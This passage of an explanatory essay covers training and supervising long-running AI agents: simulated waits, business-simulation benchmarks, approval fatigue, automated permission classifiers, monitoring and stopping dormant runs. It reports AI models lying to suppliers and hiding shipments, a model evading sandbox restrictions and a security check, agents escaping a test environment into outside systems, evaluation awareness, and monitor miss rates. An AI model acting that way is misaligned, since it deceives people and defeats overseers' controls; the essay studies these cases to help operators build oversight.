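In the invented run, the agent's most important decision may have been to ask about old orders on Monday, but the reward came 43 hours later. Working out which decisions led to a reward is called credit assignment. GRPO does little of this, since it gives every token in an attempt the same credit. The length of the pause doesn't affect that credit, because the model writes nothing while it waits.

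Events during the pause can change an attempt's score. If a colleague's commits break the agent's work in one attempt but not in another, the scores differ for a reason unrelated to the agent. The trainer can reduce this noise by giving every attempt in a group the same overnight events, and vary the events between groups so that the agent doesn't learn a single schedule.

A learned estimate of *V*(*s*), the chance of success from state *s*, can separate the causes further. Suppose the estimate is 0.6 just before the question, 0.9 after the developer's answer, and 0.7 after the agent then finds the colleague's commits. The answer raised the estimate by 0.3, and the commits lowered it by 0.2. This works only if the estimate is accurate, and an accurate estimate is hard to learn for long tasks with few successes.

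Branching is more direct. The trainer saves a snapshot at 16:25, then runs several continuations in which the agent asks and several in which it guesses. The difference in success rates estimates the value of asking. Branching needs many more continuations from the same point, which is one reason fast snapshots matter in training.

Checking the agent's work at the end of each turn also helps, because a mistake on Monday then lowers the score before Tuesday's events can obscure it. Froger and colleagues argue that checking individual actions, as Gaia2 does, supports finer credit assignment than comparing end states. Such checks can favour the route the task's author had in mind. Gaia2 limits this by letting the agent read freely and complete independent goals in any order, but the agent's changes still have to match the expected ones.

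### Training across compaction

By 10:20 on Tuesday, the agent's log is almost twice as long as its context window, so the harness will have replaced part of the log with a summary. The trainer then can't treat the run as one continuous text. To adjust the model, the trainer has to calculate how likely the model was to write each token given the input it had at the time, and on Tuesday that input began with a summary of Monday.

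Trainers usually split the run into segments wherever compaction took place. Each segment keeps its own input and gets the run's final score. A run with four compactions produces five segments, so it gets five times the weight of a run with none if the trainer averages over segments instead of weighting each run equally.

If the model writes its own summaries, training can also improve them. A summary that omits the developer's rule about business customers can lead to a failed attempt, and training then makes similar summaries less likely. But the signal is weak, because the penalty for failure is spread over everything the model wrote, not just the 2,000-token summary. There is no signal unless the final score depends on whether the model followed the rule. If the tests only cover whether customers can store a second address, training may teach the model that it can safely drop prohibitions.

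In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI has since trained models specifically not to forget instructions.

### Episodes that haven't finished

A training round can have hundreds of attempts, and a few of them will take far longer than the rest. The trainer has to decide what to do with those still running when it is time to update the model. An attempt that was cut short may lack a merged pull request, just like one that failed, but it might have succeeded with more time.

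Suppose four of eight attempts guess about old orders and finish within an hour, and two of those four are correct. The other four ask instead and would all succeed, but they are still waiting for an answer at the cut-off.

| Treatment of the waiting attempts | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Score them as failures | Guessing passes half the time and asking never does |
| Leave them out | Nothing about asking |
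| Save them and continue in a later round | Asking works every time |
| Estimate how they would have ended | Depends on the quality of the estimate |

Scoring unfinished attempts as failures is the most damaging option, because it teaches the agent not to ask questions. Leaving out long attempts also has a drawback, since it skews the sample toward quick, easy tasks, and estimates of how unfinished attempts would have ended can be wrong. ByteDance's DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, ignores attempts that hit the length limit when it updates the model.

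Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, also from 2025, used the third option. Its trainer limited how much of each attempt the model could write in one round, saved the unfinished attempts and continued them in the next. The model changes between rounds, so a continued attempt contains text from more than one version. Trainers can correct for this by weighting each token by how much more or less likely the new version is to write it than the old one was, with limits to stop a few tokens from dominating the update.

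DAPO and Kimi k1.5 dealt with long answers, not long waits for a developer to reply. A simulated clock removes most unfinished waits because an overnight wait takes no real time, leaving unfinished only the attempts that involve a lot of work. Training on real waits would require the full set of methods for handling unfinished attempts.

### Gaia2 and deadlines of minutes

Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone. People wrote 800 of them. The other 320 are variants of a subset of those, with either added noise, such as failing tools and spam, or other agents in place of apps. In February 2026, Froger and colleagues reported an overall success rate of 42% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, the best model they tested.

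The three settings of GPT-5 show that thinking longer can help or hurt. Execution scenarios require many changes in the right order, and Ambiguity scenarios test whether the agent asks for clarification when the request is unclear or impossible.

| GPT-5 reasoning | Execution | Ambiguity | Time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 39.6% | 2.3% | 34.6% |
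| High | 69.2% | 51.9% | 0.0% | 42.1% |

The highest score on the timed scenarios was 8.5%, from Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking. Removing the generation delay raised Sonnet 4's score in ordinary mode from 8.1% to 26.7%, a smaller gain than the one described earlier for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Slowness therefore explains many of the failures, but GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the scenarios when its thinking took almost no time. The harness accounts for some of the rest, because a few scenarios need several actions within a short window and the harness in these tests made one tool call at a time.

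These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The conflict between careful thought and tight deadlines probably remains, because it depends on how fast a model generates text as well as how capable it is.

For someone running the shop's agent, the Ambiguity column is more useful than the Time column. A typical timed task is to ask colleagues who should order a cab and to order one if nobody replies within three minutes. An agent that thinks for four minutes fails this task, but the same delay wouldn't matter for a question that waits overnight. Recognising an unclear request matters at any timescale, and the best model missed nearly half of the unclear requests.

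Gaia2 is also meant for training, so its checker has to be hard to fool. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the checker matched the human label 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it passed were correct. A language model judging on its own matched the label 72% of the time, and only 53% of the attempts it passed were correct, so nearly half the passes it gave as rewards in training would have gone to failed attempts.

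### A simulated year of business

Tests that simulate months usually put the agent in charge of a shop. In the original Vending-Bench, the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. According to Backlund and Petersson, the agent assumed its orders had arrived before they had. It told a sub-agent to stock goods that weren't there, got errors, looked for a nonexistent support team and announced the business was closing. When the daily fees continued, it sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges. Checking the storage inventory before first telling the sub-agent to restock would have prevented this.

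The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, has an agent run a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine, and has tools for notes and reminders. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent runs a larger business over a shorter span, with 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days. Orders arrive three days after the agent places them, and restocking a machine requires a paid visit. The agent acts during the day and then ends it, so nothing interrupts the agent between one morning and the next.

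| Test | Simulated span | What changes while the agent waits | Best result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2, timed scenarios | Up to 5 minutes | Messages, replies, cancelled rides | 8.5% | Acting too late |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | Sales, late deliveries, failing suppliers, refund demands | $16,484 | Paying too much for stock |
| AutoVend | 180 days | Sales, deliveries, spoilage, rent | 309,350 yuan, from 40,000 | Repeating a plan that has already failed |

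Google's Gemini 4 Carbon holds the Vending-Bench 2 record, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report of 15 November. GPT-6 Astra was second with $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The record is about a quarter of that estimate, which is based on a strategy rather than a person's actual result on the test.

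Working for long periods is no longer the main difficulty for the leading models. Andon Labs found that these models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices. Weaker models lose money on ordinary business decisions.

AutoVend shows more clearly what agents fail to learn over time. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple rule-based program, which turned the same 40,000 yuan into 210,970 in cash and stock. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly late in the run than early on. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash asked for 16 units of a product when the warehouse had three. It corrected the order, then repeated the original request five days later. In one of Kimi K3's runs, the agent kept buying an identical bundle of 21 products while 2,158 units of one of them sat unsold in the warehouse. Both agents had the information they needed, but the first fixed only the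 immediate problem, the second didn't notice its problem, and neither changed its underlying plan. Shi and colleagues tested each model only three times in a single simulated world, and they present these cases as illustrations rather than as a measure of how common such mistakes are.

In training, a reward based only on the final bank balance would reinforce misconduct whenever it was profitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that it was never charged for, and Opus 5.5 refused refunds. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, so a single decision could shape its conduct for the rest of the year. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the three and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so a high score doesn't require lying.

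Long tests are also expensive to train on. A simulated year costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, a GRPO group of eight attempts would cost $832 or $6,480 and produce eight final scores to learn from. A laboratory pays less to run its own model, but it still gets very little feedback for the computing it uses.

Several other 2026 tests simulate a business over a long period. Shi and colleagues describe RetailBench, which simulates a supermarket with ageing stock and late deliveries, and E-Commerce Bench, in which up to four online shops share a warehouse and receive payments late. Office work gets less attention. MetaClaw, the benchmark of 30 workdays that Apple's SCLATE compressed into a few hours, resembles the shop developer's week more closely than any vending-machine test does.

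### From simulated waits to real ones

There is a good argument that what an agent learns from simulated waits should carry over to real ones. A language model doesn't run during a wait and only receives text before and after it. If a simulator supplies the same timestamp, answer and changed files as a real wait would, the model's input is the same. If this argument is right, how well the learning carries over depends on whether the simulator is realistic about how long people take to reply, how often they don't reply, and what changes in the meantime.

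The evidence for this argument is thin. The closest studies each tested part of the problem, but none trained an agent on simulated days and then ran it on real ones. Schneider and colleagues found that practising arcade games under a running clock helps on those games, and SCLATE's tests show that a simulated clock can deliver events on time. AutoVend compared its simulated customers with eight weeks of real sales. Simulated total sales were within 0.7% of the real total, but the weekly error for each machine was 47%, compared with 56% for repeating the recent average. AutoVend didn't check how customers respond to prices, which the agent controls.

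Luna, an Andon Labs agent that uses Claude models, has managed a real shop in San Francisco since April 2026. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the problem continued for months until the lab prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and the lab's staff reviewed and carried out the decision.

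This failure is hard to reproduce in a simulation that starts each day with a report. Every late arrival was an event, but none came with a reminder that a policy existed. The agent needed to connect a message from July with a document from April, but it only sent a kind reply to each message.

The shop's finances look worse than the simulated ones. After five months, about $60,000 of the $100,000 budget remained and revenue was about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). But this is little evidence about transfer from simulation to real shops, because it comes from a single shop, and a shop with a lease and employees is harder to run than a vending machine. It is also unknown whether Luna's models had trained on anything like Vending-Bench.

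A model may also behave differently because it recognises a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, with $9,628. 新智元 relays Andon Labs' account that the model recalled details from the benchmark's paper and thought a supplier's collapse was a set-up. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result. In real use, an agent that believes its suppliers are real might do better than its test score, or might take risks that it avoided in the test.

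Anthropic has the same difficulty in its safety tests. Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour or in which direction. The direction matters a great deal for multi-day simulations, where a clock that jumps 17 hours between two messages could itself suggest to the model that it is being tested.

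Laboratories publish little about how long their training episodes last. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in June 2026 that "we're running it over a week at most", referring to reinforcement learning on single attempts. He was arguing that models trained this way are more likely to learn to seek short-term reward than to develop ambitious long-term goals. In July, OpenAI wrote that its long-running models may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks, but it was describing how the models are used rather than how they are trained.

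Shah didn't say whether the week was real or simulated time, or whether "we" meant his company or the whole field. If he meant simulated time, a month-long run is longer than anything the agents have trained on. If he meant real time, a week would hold half a year of simulated time at the 26-fold speedup of the invented run, or about three years at MetaClaw's 162-fold speedup, so some agents may already have practised on spans far longer than any task their users give them.

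A laboratory could test transfer directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, one with simulated nights, late replies and code changes, and the other with instant answers. It would then randomly assign real issues in a working project to the two copies and compare how often each asks questions, how often it builds on outdated code, and how much of its work people merge. Running a few hundred issues with waits of a day or more would take weeks, which is short compared with the time companies already spend deploying such agents.

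## Supervising a run that nobody is watching

Suppose the shop gives its agent a bigger job, such as moving the checkout to a new payment library, and lets it work from midnight to 8:00. The agent acts every 30 seconds, so it takes 960 actions. If it goes wrong at 2:00, it takes another 720 actions before the developer looks at the run at 8:00. A reliable check every 15 minutes would limit that to about 30.

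Real checks miss things, and someone or something has to act on the alarm. If *k* is the time between checks, *d* the chance that a check notices the problem, *w* the time from the alarm to the stop and *s* the time per action, the average number of actions after the mistake is about

(*k* × (1/*d* − ½) + *w*) / *s*.

On average, the first check comes half an interval after a mistake, and each miss adds a whole interval. If an agent takes two actions a minute and is checked every 15 minutes, it takes an average of 15 actions between making a mistake and being stopped, assuming the checks never miss and the stop is immediate. If each check catches only half of all problems, the average rises to 45. The true figure may be higher, because a monitor that has missed a problem once will probably miss it again.

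The delay between an alarm and the response to it can matter most. If the check raises an alarm at 2:15 but only emails a sleeping developer, the agent still takes all 720 actions. An overnight monitor therefore has to be able to pause the run without waiting for a person.

Counting actions also hides how much their consequences differ. Most of the 720 may be edits to a branch that the developer can throw away, while one wrong payment does lasting damage. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API, which customers use to build their own agents, were irreversible. At that rate, a night of 960 actions would include about eight irreversible ones.

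### Before, during and after an action

A person who must approve an action before the agent takes it can prevent any harm they recognise, including irreversible harm. Someone watching the run can't recall the first wrong email to a customer, but they can stop the agent before it sends a hundred more and spends the rest of the night's budget. Someone who inspects the work afterwards can prevent only harm that hasn't yet taken effect, for example by rejecting a faulty change that nobody has merged. By then the team has to replace any leaked password, and it can recover a deleted table only if it has a backup.

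Approving actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. An observer can catch such harm by following the whole sequence.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, covers interactive sessions in Claude Code and about a million tool calls from the public API. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months.

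The 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then declined somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more.

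People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when needed instead of approving every step. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

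When Claude stopped on its own, it had one of these reasons in most cases:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. People interrupted mainly to add context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). During an overnight run, nobody is there to answer or interrupt. An agent that stops to ask a question waits until morning, and only a limit in the harness will end a loop that a person would have stopped in a minute.

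The study is limited to one provider, its session data come from interactive use, and Claude itself labelled the reasons for stopping and the risk of each action. Anthropic's manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the estimate that 73% of API tool calls had a person in the loop is an upper bound.

Comparable figures for scheduled and overnight runs are hard to find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures, such as the 25% of interactive sessions that start with permission checks turned off, but these too describe sessions that a person opened.

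### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same August post. That is weak evidence by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor changed one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

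People may be more careful at work than the testers, who weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces manual approval. Still, the decline during a session is what you would expect from fatigue.

Reviewers on real projects show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. Justified trust may explain some of the increase, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely.

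Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts out of habit or under time pressure. This is a problem for any software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because many of those clicks don't express a preference.

Prompts can also be too vague for even a careful reader to assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `setup.py` doesn't show what the script contains.

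### Automated approval in Claude Code

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the tool results, which might contain hostile instructions. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, then a slower pass with reasoning decides whether to block it.

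Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In the overnight example, that would mean about four needless blocks. The classifier also missed 17% of the 52 real actions Anthropic had collected in which Claude went further than the user wanted. If the agent attempted three such actions in a night and the misses were independent, at least one would get through about 43% of the time.

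In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the commit history.

Other tests gave very different miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to manage software systems.

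| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| The dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The classifier changed between some of these tests, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the two highest rates come from cases where the danger depended on what the user had allowed as well as on the command. The testers chose ambiguous cases, so the 81% rate isn't what to expect in ordinary work, but it does apply to the vague instructions that people leave for an overnight run. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check.

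Anthropic's evidence from real use favours auto mode over manual approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

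After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Without a user interface, it ends the process instead. An overnight run could therefore stop at 1 a.m., so the harness should notify the developer when that happens.

### Whether fewer approvals are safer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that a system can become less safe by asking for approval more often. In one version of the paper's simulation, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer checked all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when an automated guard sent the reviewer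 only the riskier 64%.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. When it came after 50 harmless actions, the harmful request succeeded 40% of the time under a policy that escalated most routine actions, but never under one that escalated about a quarter of them.

These results follow from the fatigue built into the simulation, as Turan acknowledges in the paper. The assumption is reasonable, given that the paid testers' refusals fell from 17% to 5%. But sending fewer requests can only help so much, because about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they were fresh.

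Letting the agent work and stepping in later depends even more on noticing problems in time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on short Python tasks after being told that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people careful for a very short time.

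I think the argument for fewer approvals is right but incomplete. People reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. A plan gives them more to disagree with, so differences in attention don't fully explain the gap. But if the developer has ten minutes before bed, it's better to read the plan for the night than to answer 40 prompts.

A team can also measure how well its supervisors notice problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user catches, which gives an estimate of *d* in the formula above. It also recommends rotating people between tasks and dropping productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

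### What a monitor should look for

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and typically became visible much later. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it.

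In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A monitor that checked only whether the agent was behaving normally would have found nothing wrong, because waiting is normal. To catch the mistake, it would have needed to check whether the message had gone to the right person.

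According to the study, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the assumption that had caused the trouble. Someone who resumes a paused run should therefore correct the agent's notes and plan first, or the problem will probably return.

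Wang and colleagues also use a simple model to show why correction matters. At each step, a healthy run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If nobody corrects errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but they show how much a monitor can improve a run's chance of surviving, even if the agent's individual steps get no better.

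The findings about real runs need more checking. Claude annotated all of the runs, with no human annotators for comparison, and judging that a control could have reached an error doesn't test the control. Almost none of the runs touched outside systems. The study also looked only at failures, so it can't show how often a monitor would raise false alarms about runs that were going to succeed.

### OpenAI's long-running model

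OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes giving some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had missed.

In one case, the model was instructed to post some results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on called for publishing them on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions and published them there. Earlier models had given up when they hit those restrictions. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a security check that had blocked it. Persistence makes such a model useful for overnight work, but it also means that a single block may not stop it.

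OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it on a limited basis. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, because its models had been getting worse at this as runs went on. It also gave users better ways to inspect a long session and see the actions the model took.

The most important addition was a trajectory monitor, which checks the whole sequence of the agent's actions for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and then alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A slow response delays the work, but the agent can't take further actions while the session is paused.

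To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI graded its own system and gives no counts or false-alarm rate. The replays also differed from the originals, because the model behaves somewhat randomly and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment exactly.

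The severity ratings are open to question too. In one missed case, the model explored its user's machines and tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. An operator should rate that command by the harm it could have done.

OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access returned. This is reassuring only to the extent that its monitoring would have detected such evasion.

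### Changes since September 2026

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to much more of its own work. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a layered system. Probes that take little compute look for suspicious patterns inside the model. A second model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened in suspicious cases, and people respond to serious ones. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI also sends for review a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, which helps it find what they miss.

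Long turns can delay these reviews. For its most advanced training runs and its employees' use of Codex, OpenAI runs the model-based review at the end of each turn and at each compaction. A turn can last for hours, and an agent that reads little text may go a long time without compaction. OpenAI is therefore moving to reviews at least every 30 minutes, in which time an agent working at the pace of the overnight example would take 60 actions.

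OpenAI also replayed a July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The designers already knew about this incident when they built the system, so it was an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

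In September, an OpenAI model in training found a way onto the live internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. An agent taking one action every 30 seconds could take 36 actions in the 18 minutes before review began. Reviewing the alert that quickly also required someone on duty, which a small team doesn't have at night.

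The expanded system covers all of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic but only selected uses by customers, so a company that runs its own agents can't assume OpenAI is watching them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* placed monitoring alongside sandboxes, alignment tests and safeguards that block actions, a combination that is also sensible for an operator.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode, its automated approval setting, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Teams that want a person to approve particular actions may no longer get a prompt by default, so they have reason to check their settings.

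### Choices for an operator

Permissions come first, because they work even if nobody notices a problem. The agent that changes the shop's checkout needs its own branch and a test database, but not the live customer data, the email service or the payment account. Withholding credentials for those three prevents most of the eight or so irreversible actions in an average night.

As well as capping total time and spending, the harness can release the budget in parts. If the agent has $40 for eight hours, a limit of $5 an hour keeps a loop that starts at 2:00 from spending the rest by 3:00. A separate rule should pause the run when it stops making progress, for example after an hour without a new commit or a newly passing test. Wang and colleagues judged that rules for stalled runs could have applied to 40% of the failures they studied.

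People should approve the few irreversible actions that remain. The agent can collect its approval requests for the morning and continue with work that doesn't depend on them, as long as each approval expires if the facts behind it change. In each request, the agent should include the command and the effect it will have.

Scheduled reports let the developer notice problems without watching all night. The harness should write them from its own records and include the spending so far, commits, outside actions, blocked attempts, open questions and the next planned wake-up. The developer should read one before going to bed. If errors enter an eight-hour run as early as they did in Wang and colleagues' much shorter ones, half of them will have occurred within about 86 minutes. A developer who starts the run at 21:00 and reads a report at 22:30 would have a chance to catch those.

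Supervision can fail too. If the monitor crashes at midnight, the lack of alarms looks the same as a run without problems. The harness should therefore pause the run whenever it hasn't received a completed check for, say, 30 minutes.

### Stopping a run that is asleep

An operator can stop a working agent by ending its process, but a dormant agent has no process to end. Any event that can wake it may restart it after everyone believes it has stopped.

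Suppose the agent is waiting for approval of the migration when, at 11:00 on Tuesday, the developer decides to abandon the second delivery address and shuts down the sandbox. At 14:00 the team lead finds the old request and clicks "approve". The harness restores the sandbox, and the agent runs the migration for the abandoned feature.

A proper stop has to happen in this order:

1. Mark the run as stopped in a database that no checkpoint can restore. The harness must read this mark before every wake-up and every outside action.
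2. Revoke the run's credentials, in case a process ignores the mark.
3. Cancel its timers, scheduled polls, webhook subscriptions and open approval requests, and turn off any loop that prompts the agent again when it stops.
4. Do the same for any other agents that the run has started.
5. End the active processes and save the log and files for inspection.
6. Ask the outside services about any action that was in progress, since a payment may go through after the agent has stopped.

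The mark comes first because an event could arrive while the harness is still cancelling the others. It also prevents a timer the team has forgotten from starting the run when it fires. If an automation started the agent, the operator also has to turn off that trigger, or the next matching issue will open a new run with the same instructions.

The stop control must work independently of the model. Summer Yue's messages telling OpenClaw to stop reached the agent only as more text to read. A button that writes the stop mark directly to the database works even if the agent ignores every message.

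Teams should test their stop button on a sleeping agent, which is a harder case than the working agent they usually test. They can press stop while the agent is asleep waiting for an approval, then send the approval and move the clock past every timer. The harness should record each event and start nothing. The team should then restore a checkpoint from before the stop and try again, because the restored copy will still contain the old timers and permissions.

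## Reviewing the work that comes back

The shop's agent opens its pull request at 14:15 on Tuesday. The developer has answered one question and approved one migration, but nobody has seen how the agent built the feature. Wednesday's review is the first, and perhaps only, time a person looks at the whole change before customers use it.

In an interactive session, people can see many of the agent's choices as it makes them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 such sessions in Claude Code. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The analysis leaves out unattended runs, where people probably make even fewer decisions. Monitoring during a run may catch dangerous actions, but it isn't meant to find a misread requirement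 or a clumsy design.

### What the reviewer needs besides the code

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reviewed what vendors, maintainers and others have written about agents and code review. The most common complaint, in 35 documents, was that reviewers can't keep up. There were also 21 mentions of lost provenance, meaning nobody keeps the prompts, actions and decisions behind the code. Most came from vendors, some of which sell tools that store agent sessions. But the shop's pull request shows the problem is real, because several things the reviewer needs aren't in the changed code.

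| What the reviewer needs | In the shop's pull request | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The request and later instructions, word for word | Add a second address; business customers keep one | Good code for the wrong requirement |
| Decisions and their reasons | The notes field was too short for the delivery export | A design based on a false assumption |
| Tests, with the commit they ran on | Full suite on the final commit, with a link to the results | A pass that applies to older code |
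| Open questions | Customer support wants a third address | A guess that looks like an agreed requirement |
| Actions outside the repository | Migration run on the shop's database on Tuesday | Effects that remain if the reviewer rejects the code |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the reviewer closes the pull request without merging it, the customer table keeps its new structure, and someone has to decide separately whether to change it back.

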